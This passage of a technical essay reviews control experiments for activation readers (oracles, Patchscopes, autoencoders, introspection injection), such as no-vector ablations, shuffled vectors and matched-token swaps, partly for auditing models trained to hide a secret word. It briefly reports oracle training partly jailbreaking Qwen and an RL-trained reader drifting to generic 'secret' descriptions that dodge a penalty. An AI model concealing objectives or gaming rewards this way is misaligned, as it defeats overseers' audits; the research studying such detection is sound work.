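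All three prompts are also on sensitive topics, so an oracle that always reported censorship would have scored 9 out of 9. When given activations, the oracle distinguished sensitive topics from ordinary ones every time, which Jakkli and colleagues call a low bar. Running that comparison without activations would be more informative than the nine answers, because an oracle that always reported censorship would get the ordinary topics wrong.

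They explain the result by saying that the oracle's training partly jailbroke the model. Learning to answer varied questions about system prompts and hidden information may have made Qwen less evasive. This could explain why the oracle without activations did better than ordinary Qwen, if that gap is real. It does not explain why the oracle did worse with activations, because the trained weights are the same in both runs. That difference is only two answers and hardly needs an explanation, but perhaps activations from a model that is evading a question make the oracle more evasive too.

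The workshop version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, concludes that the oracle's answers on these topics come mainly from its own knowledge. It recommends a no-activation ablation as a standard check in future evaluations.

### Purple broccoli

On censored topics, the reader's prior and the truth agree, so a correct answer proves little. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) test cases where the two differ. They run a model on "Here is a purple broccoli", record the activations over "broccoli", and inject them at the x in "The color of x is green or purple?", with the same model as the reader. The right answer is "purple" because the source text describes this broccoli as purple, but most text about broccoli associates it with green.

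To build the test, Gong and colleagues took 1,146 object names from an image dataset. For each, they looked up the two colours that occur with it most often in RedPajama, an open reproduction of the first Llama models' training data. They then asked each model in plain text which of the two colours the object has, with the options in both orders. If the model chose the more common colour both times, the object went into that model's biased subset, and otherwise into the unbiased one. The biased subset ranged from 166 objects for Llama 2 7B to 516 for Qwen3 4B.

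The source phrase always contains the less common colour, and the score is the share of readouts that report it. Across four models, the score averaged 18.84 per cent lower for biased objects than for unbiased ones (range 11.84 to 28.47). The colours' frequencies in the text explain part of the bias. When the gap between the two colours' frequencies grew by one standard deviation, the odds of a biased answer rose by a factor of 5.7 to 9.3, depending on the model. The gap was a weak predictor for individual objects, scoring 0.58 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

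On the biased colours the readers scored between 23 and 48 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options. These wrong answers depend on the vector, so this failure differs from ignoring it. The question contains only a bare x, which gives the reader no particular reason to answer green. It answers green because the vector conveyed "broccoli" and the reader then relied on its learned association between broccoli and green.

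Telling the reader not to use its own knowledge does not reliably help. Gong and colleagues added "Do not use outside or empirical knowledge" to the question. In a similar test on gender stereotypes, this instruction raised Llama 3.2 1B's result from 3 to 47 per cent and lowered Qwen3 4B's from 35 to 2 per cent.

Their own remedy, called BALOR, uses a control run to correct the answer. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. BALOR runs the question twice, once with the vector and once with a contrasting prompt that has no injection, and combines the logits:

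corrected logits = (1 + α) · patched logits − α · unpatched logits

With α = 0, the result is ordinary Patchscopes. A larger α subtracts more of what the model would have answered without the patch. Suppose "green" leads "purple" by 4 in the unpatched run and by 1 in the patched run. With α = 1, the corrected lead of "green" is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, so "purple" wins, and its probability against "green" rises from 27 to 88 per cent. In this example, any α above 1/3 changes the answer to "purple".

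In the version that Gong and colleagues recommend, the score on biased colours rose from 39 to 72 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B, from 23 to 56 for Llama 3 8B and from 48 to 73 for Qwen3 4B. For Llama 2 7B it rose from 37 to 49 per cent, which is still no better than chance.

BALOR's unpatched run injects nothing, but its contrasting prompt replaces the x with the original word, as in "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" The run therefore measures what the reader infers from the noun. A pure no-injection control would keep the x and measure only the reader's bias toward one colour word. Subtracting the unpatched run is closer to comparing with a text-only baseline given the noun but not the adjective.

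With this choice, BALOR could answer "purple" even if the vector carried no trace of purple. If the vector merely conveyed "broccoli" less clearly than the written word does, the lead of "green" could still shrink from 4 to 1, as in the example. The less common colour is the right answer in every test item, so a method that only pushes the reader away from the usual colour will score well. Testing vectors from "Here is a green broccoli" would show whether BALOR does only this, since a faithful correction should leave those answers green.

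### What a reader does with noise

A random vector has no correct description. If the tool responds to noise with a confident description of a tax dispute, that description is certainly made up, but the result may not carry over to real vectors, because the tool might make things up only when its input is meaningless. If the tool instead repeats one word, the noise may have disrupted it for reasons unrelated to lost information.

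A fluent reply to noise is also expected, because these tools reply to almost everything. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, activation oracles answered 99.9 per cent of questions about real Llama 3.1 8B activations and scored 0.42 out of 1, while LatentQA answered all of them and scored 0.48.

False details in a readout of noise also prove little, because readouts of real activations contain them too. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared readouts of real activations from four released natural language autoencoders with the text behind each activation. They found that 76 to 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One text gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the readout contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".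 The readouts still carried useful information, since a language model that saw only them picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A researcher who injects noise therefore has to score the resulting readouts on the same questions as the real ones.

Nobody appears to have published a test that replaces the vector with nothing, an average or noise for a trained activation oracle or verbalizer. The closest published experiments are the ablations in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which passes each activation through a trained adapter before the reader model receives it. These ablations indicate that the adapter supplies the facts specific to the input, while fine-tuning the reader mainly improves how it handles the task. They change the reading system rather than the vectors, so they do not show what the trained reader would write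 if given noise.

Better evidence comes from introspection experiments, in which a model reports on a vector that researchers have injected into its activations. In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers tell Claude in the prompt that they may inject a "thought" and ask whether it notices one. To build each concept vector, they record the activation for "Tell me about {word}" and subtract the mean over other words. The subtraction removes what the word shares with the others and keeps what is specific to it, which is the reverse of a mean control.

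When the researchers injected nothing, none of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials. With concept vectors at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4. Random vectors had an effect only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

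In those trials it also said what the thought was about, with words such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". The researchers suspect that it made these up, but they cannot be sure because nobody knows what a random direction means to the model. They add that the model may still have genuinely detected something. With a noise vector, the model can be right about whether something is there, but there is no correct answer for what it is.

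The no-injection trials suggest that such words may come from the model's prior. In these trials, some unreleased versions of Claude, trained to avoid refusals, often reported a thought when none had been injected. One of them, a version of Opus 4, most often named "apple" or "elephant", which can only have come from its prior.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) used a larger noise control, with 16 prompts, 9 concepts and 10 random draws for each combination. Injecting a concept raised the probability of answering "yes" by 21.1 percentage points on average, while noise of the same length raised it by 0.24 points. One prompt was an exception. With it, noise raised the probability by 10.9 points and real concepts raised it by 45.1, so a study that used only that prompt would have found a much less specific effect.

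Both experiments rule out the idea that any large disturbance would make the model say "yes". They also show that two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, which is a weakness of noise as a control. If a reader behaves as if a random vector were absent, the noise run is equivalent to a no-injection control and provides little evidence about what a different meaningful vector would do.

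*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of unfamiliar noise in a study of systems that turn EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp, into sentences. As in an activation reader, a pretrained language model writes the output. The recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles, and the systems were supposed to recover what they had read.

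Jo and colleagues trained each system once on real recordings and once on random numbers from a normal distribution, with the same target sentences. They then tested both versions on both kinds of input. The scores below measure single-word overlap with the true sentence, in per cent, for two language models, BART and T5.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART | BART, shown the true preceding words | T5 |
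|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 | 16.64 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 39.34 | 15.42 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 | 15.95 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 39.69 | 15.54 |

BART scored slightly higher with noise than with EEG. T5 scored about one point lower when noise replaced the EEG, which might reflect a faint signal in the EEG or chance. For a sentence from a film review, the BART system trained on EEG wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the one trained on noise wrote that somebody had studied at the University of Virginia.

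The second column of scores shows how earlier work could overlook this. For those scores, the evaluator gives the model the true preceding words at every step, so it only has to guess the next one. Scores nearly tripled with both noise and EEG. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) interprets this to mean that many of the decoded words reflect the language model's prior.

The version both trained and tested on noise is the most useful for activation readers. That system has only ever received noise, so an unfamiliar input cannot lower its score. The score therefore measures what a model can learn from the desired outputs alone. For an activation reader, the equivalent control would be a second reader trained on the same questions and answers, with noise in place of every activation. This requires an extra training run, which may be why test-time controls are more attractive.

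### Can the reader's confidence replace a control?

Instead of running controls, an auditor might keep only the reader's high-confidence answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tests this on the Taboo game by sampling ten answers to each question and keeping an item only if at least eight agree. The oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time without the filter, and 94.3 per cent of the time on the 19.4 per cent of items that the filter kept. Out of 1,000 items, that is about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones with the filter, compared with 466 correct and 534 wrong without it.

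Torrielli and colleagues compared five measures of confidence on four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. The Gemma 2 9B oracle wrote "100" nearly every time, and the Qwen3.6 27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Agreement among 20 sampled answers was a much better measure. At the standard sampling temperature, the samples agreed more on a correct answer than on an incorrect one in 72 to 89 per cent of comparisons.

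Scoring each of the 20 possible words directly worked best, at 92 to 96 per cent. It also improved the answers, raising the Gemma 2 9B oracle from 22 to 59 per cent correct. Almost all the wrong free-text answers had named none of the 20 words, giving instead something like "secret" or "password", often a word from the oracle's own question. A control that compares only written answers can therefore miss much of what a reader takes from a vector. Scoring needs a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective will not have.

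Agreement depends heavily on the sampling temperature. With Gemma 2 9B, agreement and accuracy differed by 61 points on average at a temperature of 0.3 but by only 5 points at 1.5, while accuracy hardly changed. A reader's repeated answers can therefore agree almost completely and still be mostly wrong.

An oracle can also give the same correct answer repeatedly without using the vector. In the Taboo game the prior cannot be right more than 5 per cent of the time, so a precision of 94.3 per cent has to come from the activations. Other tasks don't limit the prior in this way. Asked whether Qwen is hiding something about Tiananmen Square, an oracle may say "yes" ten times out of ten with nothing at its placeholder. Agreement measures only how concentrated p(y | q, v) is on one answer. Measuring dependence on the vector means comparing that distribution with p(y | q, v′), which requires samples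 from both.

If a reader says "yes" nine times out of ten both with and without the vector, the answer passes the filter even though the vector contributed nothing. But the filter discards "gold" if the reader says it five times out of ten with the vector and never without it, although a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

An auditor who wants both kinds of evidence can sample the reader with and without the vector, and keep an answer only if the reader gives it consistently with the vector but not without it. This takes few extra samples when many items share a question, because the reader's input without a vector is then the same for all of them and one set of samples can serve them all. However, the rule also rejects every answer that the vector and the reader's prior both support, and checking those answers requires a vector from another item.

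## Giving the reader another item's vector

In a shuffled control, a reader asked which sport LeBron James plays might instead receive the activation from a tennis player's name. The vector probably supplied the answer if the reader says "tennis", but not if it still says "basketball".

If μ is again the mean vector and dᵢ is item i's difference from it, the real run injects μ + dᵢ and the shuffled run injects μ + dⱼ, where j is a different item. Both runs use the same set of vectors in a different order, so the vectors' lengths, average and correlations between entries match exactly. Shuffling doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix, and every vector is a genuine activation.

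A shuffle is usually a stricter control than noise because the reader still receives genuine activations. Suppose a reader outputs "yes" for any genuine activation and "no" for noise, and the true answer is "yes" for 70 items out of 100. It scores 70 per cent with each item's own vector and 30 per cent with noise, a gain of 40 points, even though it uses no information about the individual items. With shuffled vectors it also scores 70 per cent, so the gain is zero.

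A shuffle is a much weaker control when many items have the same answer. With 70 "yes" items and 30 "no" items, the item that supplies the vector has the same true answer as the original about 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A perfect reader would therefore still score about 58 per cent after the shuffle, only 42 points below its score with the correct vectors. In the test on censored topics, the target evaded the question every time, so swapping vectors among the three prompts would not have changed any of the right answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by always taking the vector from an item with a different answer.

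When every swapped vector comes from an item with a different answer, a perfect reader scores zero in the shuffled run. In the Taboo game, a reader that always named the word of the model that supplied the vector would be wrong every time, while a guess would be right one time in twenty. The gain over the shuffled run therefore includes the harm done by a misleading vector. Only a control with no injection shows how much better the reader is than its own default.

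It helps to score the shuffled answers twice, once against the item in the question and once against the item that supplied the vector. A reader that answers from the vector will score low against the first item and high against the second. If both scores are low, the mismatch between question and vector may simply have disrupted its answers.

A random shuffle also returns an average of one vector to its own item, however large the dataset. With 20 Taboo models, that is 5 per cent of the items. Restricting the shuffle can make this more common. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), which translates activations from one model for use in another, grouped prompts by length before shuffling. Of its 396 items, 13 had no partner of the same length and kept their own vectors, so the researchers repeated the control on the other 383. They also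 injected random vectors with matching norms. These gave zero accuracy, which ruled out that any vector of that size would work, but random vectors can't test whether any translated vector would work, as a shuffle does.

### Shuffling items, positions or entries

"Shuffled" can refer to three different operations, and a paper should state which one it used.

| What the researcher shuffles | What stays | What the shuffle destroys |
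|---|---|---|
| Vectors across items | Lengths, distribution, shared content | The match between vector and question |
| Vectors across token positions in one text | The text and the target model | The match between vector and place in the text |
| Entries within one vector | The length and the set of values | The direction, and with it nearly all content |

Shuffling vectors across positions tests a claim about where in a text the target model holds a piece of information. The researcher can inject the vector from a different token of the same text or, if the reader receives several vectors, change their order. If the reader answers "gold" from every position, it may be reading the vectors correctly, but the result doesn't support attributing the information to one token in particular.

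The choice of token position can matter a great deal. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reads the difference between a Taboo model's activation and that of the model it came from, at the same token of the same prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B, the readouts included the secret word most often at the formatting tokens around the system prompt, before the user's message. The rates were lower and more even within the user's prompt, mostly under 30 per cent, and the opening of the assistant's turn was the least informative part.

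Shuffling vectors across prompts fails as a control at positions within a shared system prompt. An activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so every prompt with the same system prompt gives exactly the same vector at each of those positions. The shuffle would replace each vector with an identical one, and the reader's output would appear not to depend on its input. To get a different vector at those positions, the researcher has to take it from a different model.

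Shuffling the entries of a single vector is close to injecting noise and has the same weakness as using a random vector. If the entries average roughly zero, the shuffled vector is almost perpendicular to the original, so a drop in accuracy shows only that the reader needed something other than the vector's length and its set of values.

A control vector can also share part of the real vector's content. The same paper builds vectors for analogies, such as Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq, by adding the activations for "Greece" and "Baghdad" and subtracting the one for "Athens". A readout of the combined vector should mention Iraq, and readouts at the position of the word itself named the right answer 80 to 87 per cent of the time across four models. Because the "Baghdad" activation might be enough to produce that answer, the researchers also read it alone as a control, and kept only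 the analogies in which its readouts never gave the answer. For those analogies, readouts of the combined vector still gave the answer 77 to 82 per cent of the time.

The control made more difference at the token that opens the assistant's turn, where the rate for Gemma 3 12B fell from 73.5 per cent on all analogies to 39.8 per cent on the restricted set. Many of the model's apparent successes there may therefore have come from one ingredient. An ordinary shuffle would not have revealed this, because it replaces the whole combination with an unrelated one.

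### The same number for every problem

Sometimes the readouts from the real run are enough to predict the result of a shuffle. If a reader gives every item the same answer, swapping vectors between items cannot change its score.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B arithmetic problems and made it answer without writing out any reasoning. They recorded its activations before it produced the first digit and asked an activation oracle which number the model would give. They tried activations from the whole prompt and from only the formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn.

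| True answer | "About to produce a number?" | "Planning to answer?" |
|---|---|---|
| −8,369 | "the number 10" | "value of 12" |
| 909 | "the number 10" | "value of 12" |
| 2,408 | "the number 10" | "value of 123456789" |
| 138 | "the number 10" | (none given) |

The same numbers came up regardless of the problem, even for 1 + 1. Whether the answer was 10 or 12 depended on the wording of the question, and the vectors had almost no effect on the written answer. One answer of 123456789 suggests that the output depended somewhat on the vector, but not in a way that would help predict the result.

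This is good evidence about the written answers but weak evidence about what information the oracle got from the vectors. Jakkli and colleagues note that the oracle may have a fixed bias towards these numbers and still rank the true answer high among its other candidates, though they did not test this rigorously. Comparing the true answer's probability when the oracle is given the real vector with its probability when the oracle is given another problem's vector would settle whether it does, because a constant bias affects both runs equally.

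### Identical tokens after different text

An ordinary shuffle changes both the tokens under the activations and the earlier text that influenced them. A reader that recovers only the tokens would pass, because another item's vector usually comes from different words. A *matched-token swap* rules this out. The researcher runs the target on two different texts that contain an identical stretch of tokens, and gives the reader only the activations over that stretch. Those activations can differ only because attention has brought in information from the earlier text. If the reader's answers never change, they depend only on the tokens or don't depend on the vector at all.

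Jakkli and colleagues built such a test from 25 pairs of problems. One version of each problem was complete, for example giving a swimming pool's length of 25 metres and width of 10 metres. The other left out something essential, for example giving only the pool's floor area of 250 square metres. Qwen3 32B reasoned about both versions, and its reasoning about the incomplete ones was visibly confused. The researchers collected 54 neutral segments from this reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", which don't reveal whether the problem was complete.

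They gave the oracle activations over these segments and asked whether the model was missing information, in three conditions. In the first two, the target wrote its own reasoning, about the complete problem in one and the incomplete problem in the other. In the third, they ran the target on the incomplete problem but inserted the exact tokens from the run on the complete problem at the point where they took the activations.

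| Problem | Tokens under the activations | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | From the complete run | 59% |
| Incomplete | From the incomplete run | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete run | 57% |

The two conditions with identical tokens got the same classification for 53 of the 54 segments. The percentages correspond to 32 segments for the complete problems and 31 for the incomplete problems with copied tokens, so the one change was in the wrong direction.

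The last two rows of the table allow the reverse comparison, since they have the same kind of problem and the same earlier reasoning but different tokens at the point of measurement. Reports of missing information fell from 42 segments to 31 between these rows, whereas changing everything before the tokens shifted the total by one. The target wrote one set of tokens itself and had the other imposed on it, which might account for some of that gap, but the pattern is what one would expect from an oracle that responds mainly to the tokens at the point of measurement.

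Without the copied tokens, the oracle would have looked more accurate than it was. The correct answer is "no" for the complete problems and "yes" for the incomplete ones. Comparing the two natural conditions would give the oracle 22 correct answers on the complete problems and 42 on the incomplete ones, or 59 per cent of 108. With matched tokens, it gets 22 and 31, or 49 per cent, which is about chance.

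The sample does not rule out a small effect. If the segments were independent, one change in 54 would be compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 10 per cent, but segments from the same problem are not fully independent. The oracle's probability of saying "missing" may also have shifted by too little to change its answer. The experiment also did not separately check whether the activations over such bland phrases differed in a way that any reader could have used.

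The summary of *Current activation oracles are hard to use* says the oracle identified the real source of the confusion 1 time in 54, but the body says 0 in 54. The abstract of the later workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, says that the oracle "cannot identify what the model is confused about" and gives no count. The 1 in the summary may come from the single segment whose classification changed. Both figures are below 2 per cent, so the conclusion is the same.

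### Editing the target's reasoning

In a second experiment by Jakkli and colleagues, the oracle's answers did change. Reasoning models often backtrack, writing "Wait" and then checking or revising what they just did. The researchers took cases where the oracle had correctly named the reason for backtracking, and edited the earlier reasoning so that the target would backtrack for a different reason. They left the tokens that supplied the activations unchanged.

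In one case the target was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. In the original reasoning it used the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and the oracle's output described exploring algebraic identities. In the edited version it checked only the last digit, and the oracle's output described uncertainty about the result "beyond the last digit". The activations came from the same few tokens in both versions, a full stop followed by "Wait,".

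Across 15 edits in mathematics, logic and physics, the oracle correctly updated its answer 8 times, gave the same response 5 times and changed to a wrong reason twice. Judged only by whether they changed, 10 of the 15 answers depended on the earlier text. But in all 8 correct updates, the oracle repeated a keyword that appeared immediately before the activations. In the multiplication example, the preceding sentence said the check covered only the "units digit".

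The keyword was outside the stretch that supplied the activations, so unless the oracle guessed, it could have obtained the keyword only through the vectors. Unlike the missing-information test, the 8 updates are therefore evidence that the oracle used its input. But anyone with the transcript could have read the same keyword, a problem known as *text inversion*, so the updates do not show that the oracle found anything else in the target's state.

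The questions may explain the difference between the two experiments. Repeating a nearby word is often a good answer to "Why is the model backtracking?", but the oracle can't learn from any single word near "That means we only need to" whether a pool's dimensions are missing. A stricter version of the edit experiment would also keep the preceding sentence or two identical and make the change further back. Such an experiment would be hard to build because many of the edits that Jakkli and colleagues tried stopped the target from backtracking or made it backtrack for an unrelated reason.

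The selection of cases also affects the score of 8 in 15. Every case began with a correct answer, and some of those must have been lucky. A lucky answer need not update correctly after an edit, so the score probably understates how often the oracle follows a change it had really detected. On the other hand, some answers may have changed through random sampling alone.

*What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) applies matched tokens to code, with a more favourable result. Qwen3.6 27B reads a program that contains a bug, with no question or hint, and an oracle describes the single activation at the end-of-file token. The control is the activation at the same token after a clean twin of the program. The oracle's false-alarm rate was 0.005 on 24 clean twins, whereas it raised false alarms for 59 per cent of the complete versions of the pool-style problems.

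After the clean twin's score is subtracted, the readouts scored 0.40 on bugs that cause crashes, 0.17 on what the evaluation calls categorical bugs, and zero on "value-class" bugs. The false-alarm rate was low, so the zero does not come from false alarms on the clean twins cancelling out correct reports. The oracle gave no useful report of value-class bugs from that activation.

### Sensitivity as a benchmark and as a reward

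AObench, the evaluations released with *Building Better Activation Oracles*, makes the matched-token swap a standard test called Activation Sensitivity, which checks whether the answers differ. The paper reports a significant improvement on this test with its revised training recipe. The overall benchmark score, adjusted so that chance is zero, rose from 0.244 to 0.435.

Of two oracles that read Qwen3.6 35B, the one made with a version of the original recipe has a sensitivity score of 0.756, and the one made with the revised recipe scores 0.911. Although the revised oracle's answers followed the vectors closely, it still gave plausible but wrong answers at a rate of 0.754 on the benchmark's hallucination test.

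The largest improvement in the benchmark came from new training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of the target's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question must be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations over it. An oracle trained on these questions has more to gain from using the vectors than one that can do well by paraphrasing the text.

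The sensitivity score could also rise for less interesting reasons. One is that the revised recipe makes answers more specific, and an oracle that always gives a vague answer like "the model is uncertain about its calculations" will score badly on this test. The recipe raised the benchmark's specificity score from 0.076 to 0.205, again with chance at zero. Answers would also differ between contexts if the oracle added a new made-up detail each time, so the researcher has to subtract the variation between repeated answers to the same activations.

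In the same paper, the researchers tried using a swap test to train oracles with reinforcement learning. A judge model scored each answer on five criteria, one of which was whether the answer changed when the activations came from a meaningfully different context. The others were specificity, insight, following instructions and not being clearly wrong. The training raised performance on some evaluations and lowered it on others, and the researchers are not confident that it made the oracle more useful. They think the main obstacle was getting the judge to tell good answers from bad ones.

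The reward combined five criteria, so the result does not show what the swap test contributed. If the reward were for change alone, an oracle could earn it by assigning arbitrary different answers to different vectors. A safer reward would require each answer to fit its own context better than it fits the other one. This would still depend on a judge who can recognise a fit, but it would give no credit for differences unrelated to the two texts.

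### A grid of hidden words against mentioned words

When every item has the same question, a shuffled control needs no new runs of the reader, because the researcher can score each existing readout against the other items' answers. Scoring every pair produces a grid, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* uses one to measure false positives.

Each row of the grid is a Taboo model and each column is a secret word. The cell Mᵢⱼ is the percentage of readouts for model i that mention word j. With 20 models, the 20 cells on the diagonal are hits and the other 380 are false positives. Any shuffle that gives every model another model's word picks one off-diagonal cell from each row, so the average over all such shuffles gives

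gain = (1/n) Σ Mᵢᵢ − (1/(n(n−1))) Σ Mᵢⱼ (second sum over i ≠ j)

where n is the number of models. This is the average hit rate minus the average false-positive rate.

The individual cells are often more useful than the average. A column of high values means that the reader mentions that word whatever it receives. A single high cell means that the reader confuses two particular models. False positives were rare for most words in the paper. The main exception was "book", which had a false-positive rate of 40 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Song" had the same problem to a lesser extent.

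The paper does not explain why these two words stand out, but it says elsewhere that the readouts typically start by labeling the text's genre and format. Books and songs are both kinds of text, so the words may come from those labels and have little to do with the Taboo game.

For an auditor, the false-positive rate decides how much a mention is worth. Suppose that 20 secret words are equally likely beforehand, and that the readouts for the "book" model always contain "book". The other 19 models would each produce the word 40 per cent of the time, so a readout that mentions it would come from the "book" model with probability

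1 / (1 + 19 × 0.4) = 0.12

or 12 per cent, even with a perfect hit rate. A word with a hit rate of only 36 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent would do much better, at 49 per cent. The paper accordingly advises auditors to compare a readout with those of other fine-tuned models before interpreting it.

The grid is also a matched-token comparison. All the models receive the same neutral prompts, such as requests for a joke about a barista or a story set at an Icelandic lighthouse, and none of the prompts mention the secret word. The tokens under the vectors and the text before them are therefore the same in every row, and only the target's weights differ. If the reader names "moon" for the "moon" model and rarely for the others, the word cannot have come from the prompt.

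*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found the same pattern using the models' own activations instead of differences. It covers 12 models, each trained from one of four base models to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The researchers read each model with the reader for its base model, which they did not train further. The model's own secret word appeared in the readouts at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. The low false-positive rate makes the modest hit rate convincing, because a reader biased towards common nouns would have produced all three words about equally often in every model.

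A grid can also show whether extra training taught a reader to use the vectors or only to mention likely words more often. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* trained two readers further with reinforcement learning, including a bonus for naming the right word, and tested them on seven Taboo models whose words were not in the training set. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average hit rate rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent, while false positives mostly stayed below 2 per cent. For Gemma 3 12B, the hit rate rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent, with false positives at or below 1 per cent.

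The average hides a change in the Qwen reader's bias towards particular words. Before the extra training, the reader mentioned "leaf" in about 5 per cent of the readouts for every test model. Training removed that bias but introduced one towards "snow", which appeared in up to 12.6 per cent of the readouts for some models other than the "snow" model. A study that reported only hits would have counted some of the mentions this bias produced on the "snow" model as successes.

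The researchers also tried to eliminate the false positives in training by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each wrong secret word in a readout. The hit rate at positions in the user's prompt rose faster at first, to about 45 per cent within 100 steps, then fell to roughly the level reached without the penalty. Later in training, the reader increasingly described the concealment itself, with words such as "hint" and "secret". The researchers suggest that this had become safer because it avoids the penalty. Such descriptions would also be true of all 20 models, so a shuffled control could not distinguish those readouts from one another.

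## How strongly the vector is injected

The controls so far remove or replace the vector. A researcher can also keep the vector and change only its strength. At zero strength, adding the vector leaves the placeholder unchanged, so the run is a no-injection control and the reader answers from its prior. At a very high strength, the vector overwhelms everything else at the placeholder, and the reader repeats itself or writes nonsense. If the reader uses the vector at all, it must do so at strengths between these two extremes.

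A plot of accuracy against strength is a dose-response curve, like those that pharmacologists draw for drugs. Take a Taboo game with 20 secret words, and a reader that guesses one of them at random when it has no vector, so that it is right 5 per cent of the time. As the strength rises, the vector determines a growing share u of its answers, and half of those are correct. The reader's accuracy is then

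0.5u + 0.05(1 − u)

If the vector comes from another model, the answers it determines are always wrong, so only the second term remains. The table gives the percentage accuracy for u = 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, followed by a strength at which the reader breaks down.

| Strength | Uses the vector, own vector | Uses the vector, another model's vector | Ignores the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 5 | 5 |
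| Weak | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Full | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Excessive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The evidence is the widening gap between the first two columns. Any large enough disturbance makes a reader fail, so the collapse in the last row doesn't count as evidence. A rise in accuracy with strength isn't enough on its own either. Strong vectors of every kind could push a reader towards "yes", which would raise its accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes", whichever item the vector came from. The control vector therefore has to be tested at every strength too.

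Under replacement, the zero-strength point on the curve puts a vector of zeros at the placeholder, which is different from leaving the placeholder alone. A trained reader has usually received vectors at only one strength, so its accuracy may fall at other strengths simply because they differ from its training. As the strength approaches zero, its answers should approach those it gives without a vector.

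### A direction without a length

The most detailed work on scale concerns the features of sparse autoencoders. A feature is one component of the autoencoder's dictionary, and its direction is the vector the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction of an activation when the feature is active. Unlike an activation, a feature's direction has no set length, so anyone who injects it has to choose one.

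In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and started its reply with "The meaning of the word "X" is". At layer 2, they replaced the activation at each X with a feature's direction multiplied by a scale, and let the model finish the sentence. They tried 32 scales between 0 and 200.

At low scales, explanations of the same feature contradicted one another. At high scales, they became generic, describing X only as a word or phrase that stands for some particular thing. That is true of anything that could replace X, so the researcher learns only what the question already implied.

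A commenter on the post noticed that explanations at high scales also drifted towards letters of the alphabet, and suspected that the letter X in the prompt was influencing them. This is plausible, because replacement at layer 2 happens too late to remove every trace of the original token. The commenter got more consistent explanations after shortening the prompt and replacing X with a special token that stands for unreadable text.

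Reading 32 explanations for every feature is impractical, so Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for a number that would identify the best scale. Their first candidate, *self-similarity*, is the cosine between the feature's direction and the model's layer-16 activation at the last prompt token. If the model has picked up the vector, some trace of it should be present at that position, where the explanation begins.

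Self-similarity continues to rise with injection strength after the explanations have turned generic. The post gives no reason, but the definition of self-similarity suggests that this happens because attention copies part of the injected direction to the last token. A stronger injection puts more of it there, whether or not the remaining layers can turn it into a description. Self-similarity can therefore show that the vector reached the last token, but not that the model could describe it. One feature, for "Sara" and "trace", had high self-similarity, but the model failed to explain it with either of the two prompts the team tried. Another had low self-similarity, although the explanations from both prompts captured some of its meaning.

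The team's rule of thumb is that explanations generally succeed when self-similarity exceeds about 0.01. This threshold is low, because two unrelated directions in Gemma 2B's 2,048-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. Comparing each feature's score with its own score at scale zero would be safer.

The second candidate was the entropy of the first token of the explanation:

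H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that the explanation starts with token t, and the entropy H is low when the model is nearly certain how to start. Entropy often had a local minimum at scales of 30 to 50, frequently where the explanations were best, and it rose as they became generic. But its lowest value was usually at a smaller scale and sometimes at zero, where the feature contributes nothing, so a model can be most certain of its first token when it is not using the vector.

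An appendix, which the team calls highly speculative, relates entropy to *mutual information*. Here that means how much the first token reveals about which feature the researcher injected:

I = H(average of p over all features) − average over features of H(p)

The team's measure uses only the second term. At scale zero, every feature gives the same distribution, so the two terms are equal and I is zero, however certain the model is. Suppose at scale 40 the model always starts with "river" for one feature and "coffee" for another. Each distribution then has zero entropy, while their average has an entropy of one bit, so I is one bit. Calculating both terms at every scale would give a dose-response curve that also compares features.

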